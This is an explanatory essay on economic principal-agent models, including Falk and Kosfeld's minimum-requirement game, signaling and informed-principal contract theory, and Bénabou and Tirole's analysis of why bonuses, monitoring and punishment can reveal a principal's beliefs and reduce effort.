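# Control as a signal of the principal's beliefs: economic models of why monitoring and restrictions can backfire

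## How can a restriction reveal what the person imposing it believes?

In economics, a principal is someone who wants a thing done and an agent is the one who does it. Examples are an employer and her employee, or a company's shareholders and its managers. By convention the principal is "she" and the agent "he". The two seldom want exactly the same thing, because the agent bears the burden of effort while much of the benefit goes to the principal. She therefore has a reason to prevent him from doing too little. She may read his e-mail, log his hours or set a minimum output. Control is the general word for any such measure that rules out or exposes the agent's worst choices.

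Economists have modeled how control can affect an agent by revealing what the principal believes, as well as by limiting what he can do. Because she chooses whether to impose it, he can consider why she did. An employer may install monitoring software because she thinks her staff are idle, and staff who infer this may then work less than before. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this possibility in a laboratory game and found that most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum.

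An agent can infer something from a restriction only if the principal knows something that the agent does not. Economists call this private or asymmetric information. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001) gives everyday examples: borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and managers know more than shareholders about how profitable the firm is. With control, the private information that matters is the principal's. It may be about the task, the agent or people in general, and it may be only an opinion.

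### The minimum-requirement game

*Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) describes Falk and Kosfeld's game, in which the agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The principal first decides whether to require the agent to give up at least 10 points. The agent then picks a whole number x, from 10 to 120 if she set this minimum and from 0 to 120 if she did not. He loses x points and she receives 2x.

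| Agent gives up (x) | Agent keeps (120 − x) | Principal receives (2x) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 10 | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 80 | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The number x stands for effort, which raises the pair's combined earnings but never the agent's own. Schnedler and Vadovic ran the game mostly with students, with each point worth ten cents. The players were anonymous and each pair played once, so an agent could not expect any later reward for being generous.

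If the agent is selfish, the principal gains from control. He gives 0 points when he is free to choose and 10 when she imposes the minimum, so her payoff rises from 0 to 20 points.

Many people are not selfish in such games, so it matters whether fairness changes the answer. The standard model of an agent who cares about how payoffs are shared comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. Their agent values his own points, but he subtracts something for any gap between himself and the other player:

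utility = own points − α × (points by which he is behind) − β × (points by which he is ahead)

Here β is at least 0 and below 1, and α is at least as large as β, since people usually mind being behind more than being ahead. At x = 0 the agent is 120 points ahead. Each point he gives narrows his lead by three, because he loses one and the principal gains two, so giving is worth it to him if 3β is greater than 1. An agent with β above one third therefore keeps giving until x = 40, where both have 80 points, and stops there because giving more would leave him both poorer and behind. An agent with β below one third gives nothing, and one with β of exactly one third is indifferent. If the principal imposes the minimum of 10, the agent who gave 0 gives 10 and the agent who gave 40 still gives 40, so control again does not reduce the principal's payoff.

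The result does not depend on Fehr and Schmidt's formula. *Intention-Based Reciprocity and the Hidden Costs of Control* (von Siemens, 2011) points out that an agent who gives a high amount when free and a middling one under control cannot be acting on a consistent ranking of payoffs alone. The minimum removes only the options from 0 to 9. An agent who chose 30 when free can still choose 30, and the alternatives he rejected are no better than before. He should therefore stay at 30, whether he is generous, envious or devoted to equality. If he drops to 15, he must care about something besides the points.

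### The direct effect and the hidden cost

Schnedler and Vadovic split the effect of control on the principal's payoff into two parts. Here x_free is what an agent gives when free to choose, and x_control is what he gives when the principal imposes a minimum.

The direct effect of enforcing the minimum is 2 × (10 − x_free) for an agent who would otherwise give less than 10, and zero for everyone else.

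The indirect effect is whatever else changes:

2 × (x_control − the larger of 10 and x_free)

The hidden cost of control is the amount by which this second quantity falls below zero. If an agent goes from 30 without the minimum to 15 with it, the direct effect is zero and the indirect effect is 2 × (15 − 30) = −30. If an agent goes from 4 to 10, the direct effect is +12 and the indirect effect is zero. Taking the larger of 10 and x_free separates the two effects, so the extra effort that the minimum forces from one agent does not mask a reduction in effort by another.

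Totals can mislead without this split. If control moves six selfish agents from 0 to 10 and four other agents from 30 to 15, the principal gains 120 points from the six and loses 120 from the four. Control has a hidden cost of 12 points per agent, averaged over all ten, but the direct effect offsets it. Her income is therefore the same with control as without it, and someone who looked only at income would conclude that control did nothing.

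The formula requires two amounts from each agent, one for when he is free and one for when he is restricted, but he faces only one of these cases in any round. Schnedler and Vadovic got both by asking every agent to commit in advance to an amount for each case, a procedure called the strategy method.

### Kindness or information

There is a problem with explaining an agent who gives 30 when free and 15 when restricted as someone returning the kindness of being left free. Von Siemens credits Falk and Kosfeld with noticing it. If agents give more when they are free, freedom leaves them with fewer points. A principal who expects this is not being kind when she leaves the agent free, because she expects to receive more.

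Von Siemens avoids this problem by assuming that agents differ and that the principal cannot tell them apart. A selfish agent benefits from being left free, because he keeps 120 points instead of the 110 he would keep if restricted. A reciprocal agent, who answers kindness with kindness, is worse off if he ends up giving 30 points when free instead of 15 when restricted. Von Siemens scores the better option for each type of agent as +½ and the worse option as −½, and measures the principal's kindness as the average score over the types she might be facing. With these numbers, leaving agents free counts as kind whenever more than half of them are selfish. A reciprocal agent then rewards the principal for leniency that mostly benefits other people. This account of gratitude is slightly odd but consistent, and it implies that a hidden cost does not by itself prove that the agent has learned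 anything.

The other prominent models, as von Siemens notes, all rest on signaling: the agent reacts to what the principal's choice reveals.

### Updating on a restriction

The framework for such models is the signaling game, which *Signalling* (Kreps and Sobel, 1994) sets out in general form. A sender knows something, her "type", that a receiver does not. The receiver starts with a probability for each type, sees the action the sender picks, revises his probabilities and responds. In the paper's running example, the sender is selling a used car that is either sound or a lemon, and the action is the length of the warranty. In the minimum-requirement game, the sender is the principal, her type is what she believes, her action is to restrict or not, and the agent's response is x. Unlike the owner of a good car, who wants the buyer to learn that it is good, a principal who sets a minimum usually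 does not want to reveal her doubts. She wants the 10 points, and reveals her doubts as a side effect.

How much a restriction reveals about a principal's beliefs depends on how often each type of principal restricts. Suppose that half of all principals are pessimists about agents and half are optimists, and that pessimists restrict 80% of the time and optimists 20%. Out of 100 principals, 40 of the 50 pessimists and 10 of the 50 optimists then restrict. Since 40 of the 50 principals who restrict are pessimists, an agent who is restricted should raise his estimate of the chance that his principal is a pessimist from 50% to 80%.

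This is Bayesian updating, the revision of a probability in proportion to how well each possibility predicts what one has seen. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

chance of a pessimist, given a restriction = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The result depends on the ratio of the two rates, here four to one. If pessimists restricted 8% of the time and optimists 2%, restrictions would be rare, but each would be just as informative. If the rates were 90% and 80%, a restriction would raise the agent's belief that the principal is a pessimist only from 50% to about 53%. The result also depends on the agent's initial belief. With the original rates but only one pessimist in ten principals, a restriction raises that belief from 10% to about 31%, so he should still think the principal is more likely to be an optimist.

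An agent who is not restricted also learns something. Of the 50 principals who do not restrict, 10 are pessimists, so he should lower his estimate of the chance that his principal is a pessimist from 50% to 20%. Half of the agents end at 80% and half at 20%, which averages to the 50% they all began with. Bayesian beliefs always average out in this way, so restrictions by some principals cannot make agents who reason correctly think worse of principals on average.

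If every principal restricts, whether pessimist or optimist, the agent's estimate that his principal is a pessimist stays at (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1), or 50%. The same happens if a coin flip decides, since the coin lands on "restrict" equally often for both kinds of principal. The agent faces the same minimum of 10 points as before, but he learns nothing from it about the principal.

### Separating and pooling equilibrium

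So far the rates at which principals restrict have been assumed. In a signaling model they must follow from an equilibrium, which is a pattern of behavior in which each party does as well as it can given what the other does, and the receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Kreps and Sobel define two pure cases. In a separating equilibrium each type of sender acts differently, so the action reveals the type. If pessimists always restricted and optimists never did, a restriction would raise the agent's estimate of the chance that the principal is a pessimist from 50% to 100%. In a pooling equilibrium all types take the same action, so the agent's estimate stays at 50%. Kreps and Sobel add that other cases are possible. The 80/20 pattern lies between the two pure cases because a restriction only partly reveals the principal's type.

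Which case arises depends on what control is worth to each kind of principal. In the earlier example, agents are either selfish (giving 0 when free and 10 under the minimum) or voluntary givers (giving 30 when free and 15 under the minimum). A pessimist who thinks 70% of agents are selfish expects 18 points if she leaves the agent free and 23 if she restricts him, so she restricts. An optimist who thinks 40% are selfish expects 36 points from a free agent and 26 from a restricted one, so she leaves him free. Restricting pays only if the principal thinks more than 60% of agents are selfish, so her choice reveals which side of that threshold her belief is on. *Distrust*, the first version of Falk and Kosfeld's paper (2004), makes the general point that restricting is optimal for a principal who expects the agent to behave opportunistically.

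The separation in this example depends on the voluntary givers' reaction. If they gave 30 either way, both principals would gain from imposing the minimum, the pessimist 14 points on average and the optimist 8, because imposing it costs nothing in this game. Both would restrict, so a restriction would reveal nothing about their beliefs. The hidden cost therefore helps make the choice informative by giving an optimist a reason not to restrict. An ordinary cost could have the same effect. If setting a minimum cost the principal 10 points in paperwork, the pessimist would still set one for a gain of 14, but the optimist would not for a gain of 8.

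In a pooling equilibrium where every principal restricts, an agent who is left free sees something that should have had zero probability. Applying Bayes' rule would then mean dividing zero by zero, and Kreps and Sobel explain that the basic definition of equilibrium places no limit on how a receiver responds to such a surprise. If the agent would take freedom as a sign of optimism and give much more in return, an optimistic principal does better to leave him free, and the pooling breaks down, but it survives if he wouldn't react. Economists have proposed further rules about which beliefs are reasonable in this situation, but the basic model allows both outcomes.

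### Three conditions

For a restriction to lower effort through what it reveals, three things have to be true:

1. The principal knows or believes something that the agent does not know.
2. Her choice whether to control depends on it.
3. The agent cares about it, enough to change what he does.

Signaling models assume that the principal knows something the agent does not. Von Siemens doubts that this holds in many workplaces. Experienced workers in a stable job may already know the local norms, their own abilities and their boss's character, so they would learn little from a new restriction. He proposes using such workers to test the theories against each other. A signaling model predicts that the hidden cost of control is small among them, while his kindness model predicts that it is as large as among other workers.

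Whether a minimum is imposed does not depend on what the principal knows if it is decided by a coin toss, required by law or set by an experimenter, or if every principal would impose one regardless of her beliefs.

The last condition, that the agent cares about what he infers, can fail if he is selfish. He may be certain that the principal is a pessimist and still give 10 points. The signaling models differ mainly in which inference matters to the agent. He may learn that the task is unpleasant or unrewarding, that he is not up to it, that most other people shirk, or that the principal expects little of him. The first two can hardly explain behavior in the minimum-requirement game, because the instructions give the cost and return of every point, giving points away takes no skill, and the principal has never met the agent. If he lowers x because of something he has inferred, the inference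 is most likely about what she thinks people are like or what she expects from him.

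## When does the choice of a contract give away what the principal knows?

In most of contract theory, the agent has the private information. He knows how able he is or how hard he works, and the principal chooses the best terms she can without knowing this. If she has information of her own, he can learn something from her offer. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, note that a seller's warranty can therefore raise what a buyer will pay in two ways, by covering him and by improving his opinion of the good.

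*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) describes a dilemma for a principal with private information. What she knows may affect which terms she prefers, but to conceal it she must choose terms that do not depend on it. An employer who wants to monitor her staff because she expects them to shirk faces this dilemma.

Myerson's answer begins with the principle of inscrutability, under which one can analyze such problems as if every type of principal offered the same contract. This is possible because the contract can leave decisions to the principal. Suppose that pessimistic employers would offer a job with monitoring and optimistic ones a job without it. Both could instead offer a contract that lets the employer decide about monitoring after the worker has signed. Each would then make the same choice about monitoring as before, but the offer would reveal nothing. The worker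 would learn the employer's opinion only when she decides, which is still before he chooses his effort. The principle therefore concerns what he knows when he signs, and control can still be informative afterwards.

An exception can arise when the other parties can refuse the offer and fall back on some default game. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) points out that their prospects in that game may depend on what they believe about the principal, so she may want her offer to reveal what she knows. For example, a firm that proposes a settlement to a rival may want to show that it would fight hard in court, since this makes refusal less attractive.

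### Private and common values

Economists say that a setting has private values if the principal's information does not enter the agent's payoff, and common values if it does. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026), in *Neutral Optimum in Private-Values Settings*, give a formal definition, which for a single agent with no private information of his own comes down to

agent's payoff(z, t) = agent's payoff(z, t′)

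for every outcome z and any two types of principal t and t′. An outcome includes everything the agent does and receives. If a seller privately knows what else she could do with her good, values are private, because this makes no difference to a buyer who gets the good at a given price. If she privately knows its quality, values are common.

With private values, secrecy tends to help the principal. In *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, Maskin and Tirole (1990) found that, apart from special cases, she does strictly better than if the agent knew her information. The agent must be willing to accept the contract and willing to do his part. If he knew her type, the contract would have to meet both requirements for that particular type. If he doesn't, it has to meet them only on average over the types she might be. One type can then exceed the first requirement and fall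 short of the second, while another type does the reverse. Maskin and Tirole compare this to a market in which the types trade slack, each giving up what it values less.

The minimum-requirement game has private values if the agent is selfish, since the points he keeps do not depend on what the principal believes. More generally, an agent who knows his own tastes and abilities and cares only about money loses nothing by learning that the principal distrusts him, and he has no reason to work less because of it. (In a lasting job he might have one, since a distrustful employer may be slower to promote him. Her opinion then affects his income, and values are no longer private.)

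A hidden cost of control can therefore work through information only if what the principal knows affects the agent's payoff in some further way. The effect can be material, as in Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 model, where the principal knows more than the agent about the task or his ability. It can also be psychological, if the agent cares what the principal thinks of him or wants to behave as other people do.

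### The sorting condition

The principal's choice must also depend on what she knows. For each type of principal, define

gain from control = her payoff if she controls − her payoff if she does not

The sorting condition requires this gain to be larger for one type than for another, given the same behavior by agents. In the example, the pessimist, who thinks 70% of agents are selfish, gains 5 points by restricting, while the optimist, who thinks 40% are, loses 10. The condition holds because the minimum helps the principal only against selfish agents, and the pessimist expects more agents to be selfish.

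Whenever an optimist wants to control, a pessimist therefore does too, so control cannot be a sign of optimism. It need not be a sign of pessimism either, because both types restrict when voluntary givers do not react to the minimum, even though the sorting condition still holds. If optimists gained more from control than pessimists, control would suggest optimism. For example, an employer who expects excellent work and plans to reward it may have more use for detailed records than one who expects little, and a worker who knew this could take the records as a compliment.

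*Neo-Optimum* contains a standard example of sorting, adapted from Michael Spence's job-market model. A worker privately knows her productivity θ. Her payoff from a task of difficulty e at wage w is w − e/θ. She proposes the terms, so she is the principal and the employer is the agent. Let θ be 1 for a less productive worker and 2 for a more productive one. Each extra unit of difficulty then lowers the less productive worker's payoff by 1 and the more productive worker's by only 0.5, so the more productive worker can gain from a task that the other would avoid.

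### Why signaling games have many equilibria

Suppose the worker first chooses e, and employers then pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. In one equilibrium, the productive worker chooses 1.8, the less productive worker chooses 0, and employers believe that anyone who chooses less than 1.8 is the less productive type. The productive worker gets 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. She would get at most 1 by choosing less, so she has no reason to. The less productive worker gets 1, and would get only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 by imitating her.

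The same reasoning works with any number from 1 to 2 in place of 1.8. In other equilibria, both workers choose 0 and earn the average wage, because employers would not think better of anyone who chose more. All of these outcomes depend on what employers would believe about a worker who made a choice that nobody makes. Bayes' rule does not determine those beliefs, and experience never corrects them.

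Economists call extra rules that limit such beliefs refinements. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. When the receiver sees an unexpected action, he should consider which types could gain from it if he responded as favorably as possible. If one type could gain and another could not, he should rule out the second. Suppose that in the equilibrium at e = 1.8, a worker chooses 1.2 instead. The less productive worker would get at most 0.8, which is less than the 1 she already gets. The productive worker could get 1.4 instead of 1.1. Employers should therefore conclude that a worker who chooses 1.2 is productive, and the equilibrium breaks down. Only the equilibrium at e = 1, where the productive worker gets 1.5, survives.

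The criterion also eliminates pooling, which can leave both types of worker worse off. If three quarters of workers are productive and all choose 0, each earns 1.75. But choosing 0.4 could bring a productive worker 1.8 and the other type at most 1.6, so under the criterion that choice identifies her as productive, and pooling breaks down. Productive workers then end up with 1.5 and the others with 1. Mylovanov and Tröger think this implausible when the informed party proposes the terms, since she should be able to steer both sides to an equilibrium she prefers. Their refinement, the neo-optimum, selects whichever of the two outcomes productive workers prefer. In this example, that is pooling if more than half of workers are productive and separation if fewer are.

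Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, studied the common-values case using a game in which the principal proposes a contract, the agent accepts or rejects it, and they then carry it out. A worker in this game can propose a menu that offers a wage of 1 for no task or a wage of 2 for a task of difficulty 1. The employer breaks even on each option, so he can accept the menu whatever he believes about her type. She can therefore secure 1 or 1.5, depending on her type. Maskin and Tirole show that the equilibrium outcomes are those that give every type at least as much as the best arrangement that is safe for the employer in this way. This excludes the wasteful equilibrium at 1.8, but with three quarters of workers productive it allows both separation and pooling at 1.75. Dosis (2016), in *On the Informed Principal Model with Common Values*,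 later obtained results that differ significantly from theirs, so the set of equilibria is not fully settled.

Models of control can have the same ambiguity, so a prediction that monitoring reveals distrust may depend on which equilibrium refinement the modeler chooses, as well as on the facts about principals and agents.

### Leaving out a clause

What a contract omits can also reveal what the principal knows. Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, modeled a principal who leaves out a useful clause because asking for it would make her look bad. In the summary of the model by Hartman-Glaser and Hébert (2019), in *The Insurance is the Lemon*, the principal is informed and risk-averse, while the agent is uninformed and risk-neutral. It would be efficient for the agent to insure her, but asking for insurance suggests that she expects to need it.

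In an invented example, an owner hires a contractor for a project that may break down. A breakdown costs her 100 and him 50. The chance of a breakdown is 10% if the project is good and 40% if it is bad, and only she knows which it is. Each unit of loss she bears counts as 1.5, because she would have to borrow on poor terms to cover it. He charges his expected loss on top of his ordinary pay, which is the same throughout and can be ignored. She can spend 4 to draft a clause that makes him cover her loss. If he knew the quality of the project, her costs would be as follows.

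| Project | Clause? | Contractor's fee | Risk the owner bears | Drafting | Total cost to owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 15 | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Good | No | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Bad | Yes | 60 | 0 | 4 | 64 |
| Bad | No | 20 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

Both owners would include the clause. Now suppose he does not know the quality and half of all projects are good. If both owners asked for the clause, he would expect to lose 25% of 150, so he would charge 37.5, and the owner of a good project would pay 41.5 in all. She does better to leave the clause out, because even if he then took her project for a bad one, she would pay a fee of 20 and bear a risk worth 15, for a total of 35.

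Once the owner of a good project leaves the clause out, only owners of bad projects ask for it, and the agent charges them 60. The owner of a bad project could also leave it out and cut the fee to 5, but she would then bear a risk worth 60. Her total would be 65, compared with 64 with the clause, so she keeps it. The agent can therefore infer from a missing clause that the project is good. The owner of a good project pays 20, one more than if the agent had known her project was good, and forgoes insurance that was worth its cost. The sorting condition holds because going uninsured costs her 15 but would cost the owner of a bad project 60.

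Spier proves that when clauses are costly to draft or enforce, contracts are less complete under asymmetric information than under full information. Herold's later model of incomplete contracts applies similar reasoning to trust. In that model, the principal leaves out incentives to avoid signaling distrust.

In *Measurement Distortion and Missing Contingencies in Optimal Contracts*, Allen and Gale (1992) try to explain why some contracts leave out clauses that depend on a measurement. Financial securities, for instance, seldom tie payments to accounting figures. They show that when the parties can manipulate the measurement and do not fully know each other's type, a contract that ignores it can be optimal. A firm that offers to pay according to its own accounts may lead others to suspect that it is good at adjusting them.

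In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) doubt that private information alone can explain missing clauses. They accept that it plays a part in some cases. For example, a buyer who suggests a low penalty for breach may lead the seller to think that breach is likely. But they argue that asymmetric information generally distorts a term without removing it. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of insurance, low-risk customers buy less than full cover to set themselves apart from high-risk ones, but they still buy some. They point out that this is why Spier has to add a fixed cost of writing or enforcing clauses.

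In the example, if drafting were free, the owner of a good project could ask the contractor to cover 10 of her 100. She would pay a fee of 6 and bear remaining risk worth 13.5, for a total of 19.5 instead of the 20 she pays without a clause. The owner of a bad project would gain nothing by copying her, since she would pay 60 either way. So the clause would survive at a tenth of its size. But it would save the owner of the good project only 0.5, so any drafting cost above 0.5 would eliminate it. If the contractor knew whether the project was good or bad, only a drafting cost above 5 would eliminate the clause.

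There is at least one exception, which Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart acknowledge. Hartman-Glaser and Hébert model lenders who could insure home buyers by linking mortgage payments to an index of house prices. Only the lenders know whether the index tracks the prices that matter to the borrower. For example, a borrower who receives 1 dollar would repay 8/3 dollars if the index is high and nothing if it is low. Both are equally likely, so she repays 4/3 on average, a premium of 1/3. This premium just compensates the lender for risk if the index is accurate, but is pure profit if the index is worthless. A lender with a worthless index is therefore at least as keen to make the offer, and a borrower who suspects this turns it down. As a result, lenders may never offer the clause, even with no drafting cost, but the model also has an equilibrium in which they offer it whenever the index is good.

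Hart's point also applies to monitoring. An employer who can choose how much to check might show trust by checking somewhat less. She would stop checking altogether only if even a little checking brought a fixed expense or a fixed amount of resentment. The minimum-requirement game cannot distinguish these cases, because the principal can choose only a minimum of 10 or no minimum.

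## Can control tell agents that the task is bad or that they are not able?

In the minimum-requirement game, the agent learns everything about his task from the instructions. A pupil or a new employee, however, may not know how tedious the work is or whether he will be good at it, while the person who assigns it may have watched many others try. Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, modeled what such an agent can infer from the way his principal tries to motivate him. They use the sociologist Charles Cooley's term, the looking-glass self, for the way the agent learns about himself by working out why the principal treats him as she does.

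The main version of their model concerns bonuses. Delegation and punishment follow from similar reasoning.

### Why a bonus can be bad news

An agent decides whether to attempt a task. Trying costs him c, in effort or boredom, and succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to him and W to the principal, who can promise him a bonus b if he succeeds. Failure is worth nothing to either of them. Both know θ, V and W, but only the principal knows c. The game has three steps:

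1. The principal learns c and announces b.
2. The agent sees b and gets a private signal σ about c, perhaps from friends or from his first hours on the job.
3. He tries or does not.

The signal is a number from 0 to 1, and high numbers are relatively more likely when the task is easy.

If the agent knew c, he would try whenever θ(V + b) was at least c, so a larger bonus could only encourage him. Since he does not, he compares θ(V + b) with the cost he expects, given both his signal and the bonus. A better signal lowers that expected cost, so he tries if his signal reaches some threshold σ\*(b). Let G(σ\*(b)|c) be the chance that his signal falls short of the threshold when the true cost is c. The principal's expected payoff is then

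θ[1 − G(σ\*(b)|c)](W − b)

This is the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the chance that he makes one, times what she keeps after paying the bonus.

Bénabou and Tirole's Proposition 1 has three parts, all about bonuses that principals actually offer in equilibrium.

(i) *A larger bonus makes the agent more likely to try.* If a smaller bonus produced at least as much effort, no principal would pay the larger one.

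(ii) *Principals offer larger bonuses for worse tasks.* Suppose W is 20 and the possible bonuses are 0 and 5. The principal keeps 20 from a success without the bonus and 15 with it, so she does better without it if she still gets more than 75% of the attempts she would get with it. Say that everyone tries for a bonus of 5, and that without one 90% try an easy task and 50% try a hard one. For each unit of θ, the principal with the easy task expects 18 without the bonus and 15 with it, while the principal with the hard task expects 10 without it and 15 with it, so only the principal with the hard task offers the bonus.

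The general proof uses only the fact that each principal likes her own choice at least as well as the other's. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument. Let b₁ be the best bonus when the cost is c₁, and b₂ the best when it is a higher cost c₂, and write σ₁ and σ₂ for the two thresholds. Comparing each principal's payoff from the two bonuses gives

[1 − G(σ₁|c₁)] / [1 − G(σ₂|c₁)] ≥ (W − b₂) / (W − b₁) ≥ [1 − G(σ₁|c₂)] / [1 − G(σ₂|c₂)]

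The left ratio is the effort that b₁ produces relative to b₂ when the task is easy, and the right ratio is the same comparison when the task is hard. Raising the threshold always loses a larger share of agents when the task is hard than when it is easy, because good signals are scarcer. The left ratio can therefore be larger only if b₁ has the higher threshold, which by part (i) means that b₁ is the smaller bonus.

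(iii) *A larger bonus lowers the agent's opinion of the task, whatever his own signal.* The agent infers from the bonus that the task's cost lies within a certain range, and larger bonuses imply higher ranges. A good signal can move his estimate within that range but not out of it. His lower opinion outlasts the bonus, so he will be less willing to do the same task, or a similar one, without extra pay.

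By part (i), a principal who understands the agent never offers a bonus that reduces effort on the task it rewards, so any damage must appear later or in other tasks. Explaining the immediate fall in effort that Falk and Kosfeld found would require a different model or a principal who had misjudged her agent.

### The trust effect and the profitability effect

In this model, the cost c matters to the principal only because it affects whether the agent will try. She offers more for an unpleasant task because she fears that his own signal has discouraged him. Bénabou and Tirole call this the trust effect.

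A bonus reveals nothing about the task if the principal can predict the agent's signal exactly. Bénabou and Tirole (2000), in *Self-Confidence and Social Interactions*, an earlier version of the paper, explain that she would then know how he would respond to each bonus. Suppose she knows that he will try for a bonus of 3 and for nothing less. His decision depends on his beliefs about the task, not on what it is really like, so 3 is the cheapest bonus that works whether the task is pleasant or horrible. She offers 3 either way, and he learns nothing from it. A bonus can be informative only because a principal with a bad task has more reason to worry about the agent's signal.

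The profitability effect, which does not depend on such worries, arises when the principal's information changes which policy is most profitable for her, even if the agent's effort would be the same under every policy. For example, an employer may gain more by giving freedom to an able employee than to a less able one. Here the sorting condition applies directly to the principal's payoff, so her choice can be informative even if the agent has no private signal.

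### When the agent doubts his ability

The same results hold if the agent knows the cost of the task but not his chance of success. Let V be 10, c be 6 and W be 20, and let an able agent succeed with probability 0.8 and a less able one with probability 0.4. An able agent who knew his ability would expect 8 from trying, more than the cost, so he would need no bonus. A less able agent would expect only 4, but a bonus of 5 would raise this to 0.4 × 15 = 6, just enough to make him try. No principal would offer 5 to an able agent, so the offer reveals low ability, though it still gets the agent to try.

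Some principals of less able agents offer a bonus of 0, as principals of able agents do. If every less able agent were offered 5 and every able one 0, an agent offered 0 would be sure that he was able, and he would always try. The principal of a less able agent would then do better by offering 0, earning 0.4 × 20 = 8 rather than 0.4 × 15 = 6.

How many do so depends on how the agents respond. As more of them offer 0, the absence of a bonus becomes weaker evidence of ability, and agents with poor signals stop trying. The two offers are equally good for such a principal when

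0.4 × (chance he tries without a bonus) × 20 = 0.4 × 15

which makes the chance 75%. The agent, for his part, tries if he thinks it at least 50% likely that he is able, because his expected chance of success is then at least 0.6 and his expected gain at least 6.

To complete the example, suppose half of all agents are able, and the signal has density 2σ for an able agent and 2(1 − σ) for a less able one. The threshold without a bonus is then about 0.13, and 75% of less able agents and 98% of able ones reach it. Agents exactly at the threshold are indifferent only if principals of less able agents offer no bonus about 15% of the time and a bonus of 5 about 85% of the time. If 80% of agents were able, these principals would offer no bonus about 62% of the time, and if more than about 87% were able, no principal would offer one. Bénabou and Tirole prove that, in general, bonuses become rarer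 as agents become more self-confident.

In other equilibria, the shared offer is a small bonus instead of 0. A refinement somewhat stronger than the intuitive criterion rules these out.

The principal can also show confidence by paying a fixed wage in advance, if she is able to. As long as the agents' own signals are not too informative, there is an equilibrium in which an able agent gets a wage of 2 and no bonus, while a less able one gets no wage and a bonus of 5. The principal of a less able agent would earn 8 − 2 = 6 by making the able agent's offer, which is no more than she earns already. The principal of an able agent earns 16 − 2 = 14. This is a profitability effect, because an advance payment is a better investment when the agent is likely to succeed. It does not arise when the principal's private information is about how unpleasant the task is.

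### Why raw comparisons mislead

The example with no fixed wage and equal numbers of able and less able agents produces these results:

| Bonus | Agents who are able | Agents who try | Agents who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 95% | 72% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 40% |

The bonus helps the less able agents who get it, raising their success rate from 30% to 40%. But someone who compared the success rates of agents with and without bonuses would conclude that bonuses do harm even in the short run, because principals give them to the agents who would otherwise do worst. Bénabou and Tirole point out that an observer could also notice how many people work without a reward and decide that rewards hardly matter.

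Acting on either conclusion would make results worse here. If the company abolished bonuses, not getting one would no longer be a sign of ability, and agents would have only their own signals to judge by. Only 75% of the able agents and 25% of the less able ones would try, and the overall success rate would fall from 59% to 35%.

The same caution applies to monitoring. If closely watched teams perform worse than others, it may be because managers watch the teams they have doubts about.

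### From rewards to control

Bénabou and Tirole model supervision as the alternative to delegation. An agent comes up with a project, which succeeds if he is good. The principal knows the probability θ that he is. If she delegates, he carries out the project as it stands. If she supervises, she pays a monitoring cost C and can turn a failing project around with probability x. When the agent makes the effort, her payoff is

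- θW if she delegates
- [θ + (1 − θ)x]W − C if she supervises

With W = 20, x = 0.5 and C = 4, delegation gives the principal a higher expected payoff than supervision if θ is above 0.6. For an agent with θ = 0.8, she expects 16 from delegating and 14 from supervising. For one with θ = 0.4, she expects 8 from delegating and 10 from supervising. Supervision is most useful when the agent is likely to fail. Because of this profitability effect, delegation tends to be good news about his ability.

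The trust effect works in the opposite direction. Suppose success is worth 10 to the agent if he gets the credit for it, and trying costs him 6. If supervision convinced the second agent that θ was 0.4, he would expect 4 and would not start, so the principal would have nothing to supervise. She may therefore delegate to keep him motivated, although she would prefer to supervise him if he already knew his ability. Bénabou and Tirole prove that delegation always raises effort in their model and that principals delegate more than they would if agents knew what principals know. But delegation is reliably good news only if the agent's own signal is not too informative. Otherwise principals would have too much reason to delegate to weak agents to reassure them.

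They present this result as consistent with the management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer's observation that closely monitored employees may infer that they are not trusted and so not trustworthy. The match is only partial, because supervision in the model reveals doubts about the agent's competence, while Pfeffer was writing about employees' honesty.

Punishment works like a negative bonus. Punishing a child for smoking hurts the parent as well as the child, so the parent threatens a more severe punishment if she expects the child to find smoking attractive. A severe threat therefore suggests that smoking is enjoyable. Bénabou and Tirole call this the forbidden fruit effect.

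Control can weaken restraint when monitoring fails. Suppose a teenager thinks smoking would give him pleasure worth 5 but lose him 6 in health and money, so he does not smoke. His parents then threaten a punishment with an expected loss to him of 4, and he infers that the pleasure must be worth more like 8. At home, where they would catch him, he still abstains, because he would lose 6 + 4 = 10. At a friend's house, where he knows they cannot catch him, he still believes the pleasure is worth about 8 but would lose only 6, so he smokes. Without the threat, he would have abstained in both places, because he would still have thought the pleasure was worth only 5.

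Not every intervention signals that the task is bad or the agent is weak. Bénabou and Tirole contrast a professor who helps a student finish a thesis with one who offers to write a paper with him. A weak student needs more help to pass, so the help may suggest weakness. But a joint paper is worth more to the professor if the student is talented, so her offer suggests that she thinks he is. Similarly, a manager who gets performance pay together with a promotion to run a new division has reason to feel trusted. Bénabou and Tirole also expect hidden costs to be more common in schools than in ordinary jobs, because children know less about their own abilities and because workers with the same job description usually work on the same terms.

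### Tests of the theory

Psychologists had found long before this model that rewards can reduce later interest in a task. In *Two experiments on the interaction of information, incentives and motivation* (2019), the economist Anton Suvorov explains why those studies do not test the model. The experimenters set the rewards, but participants did not know what the experimenters stood to gain, so they had little basis for inferring anything from a reward.

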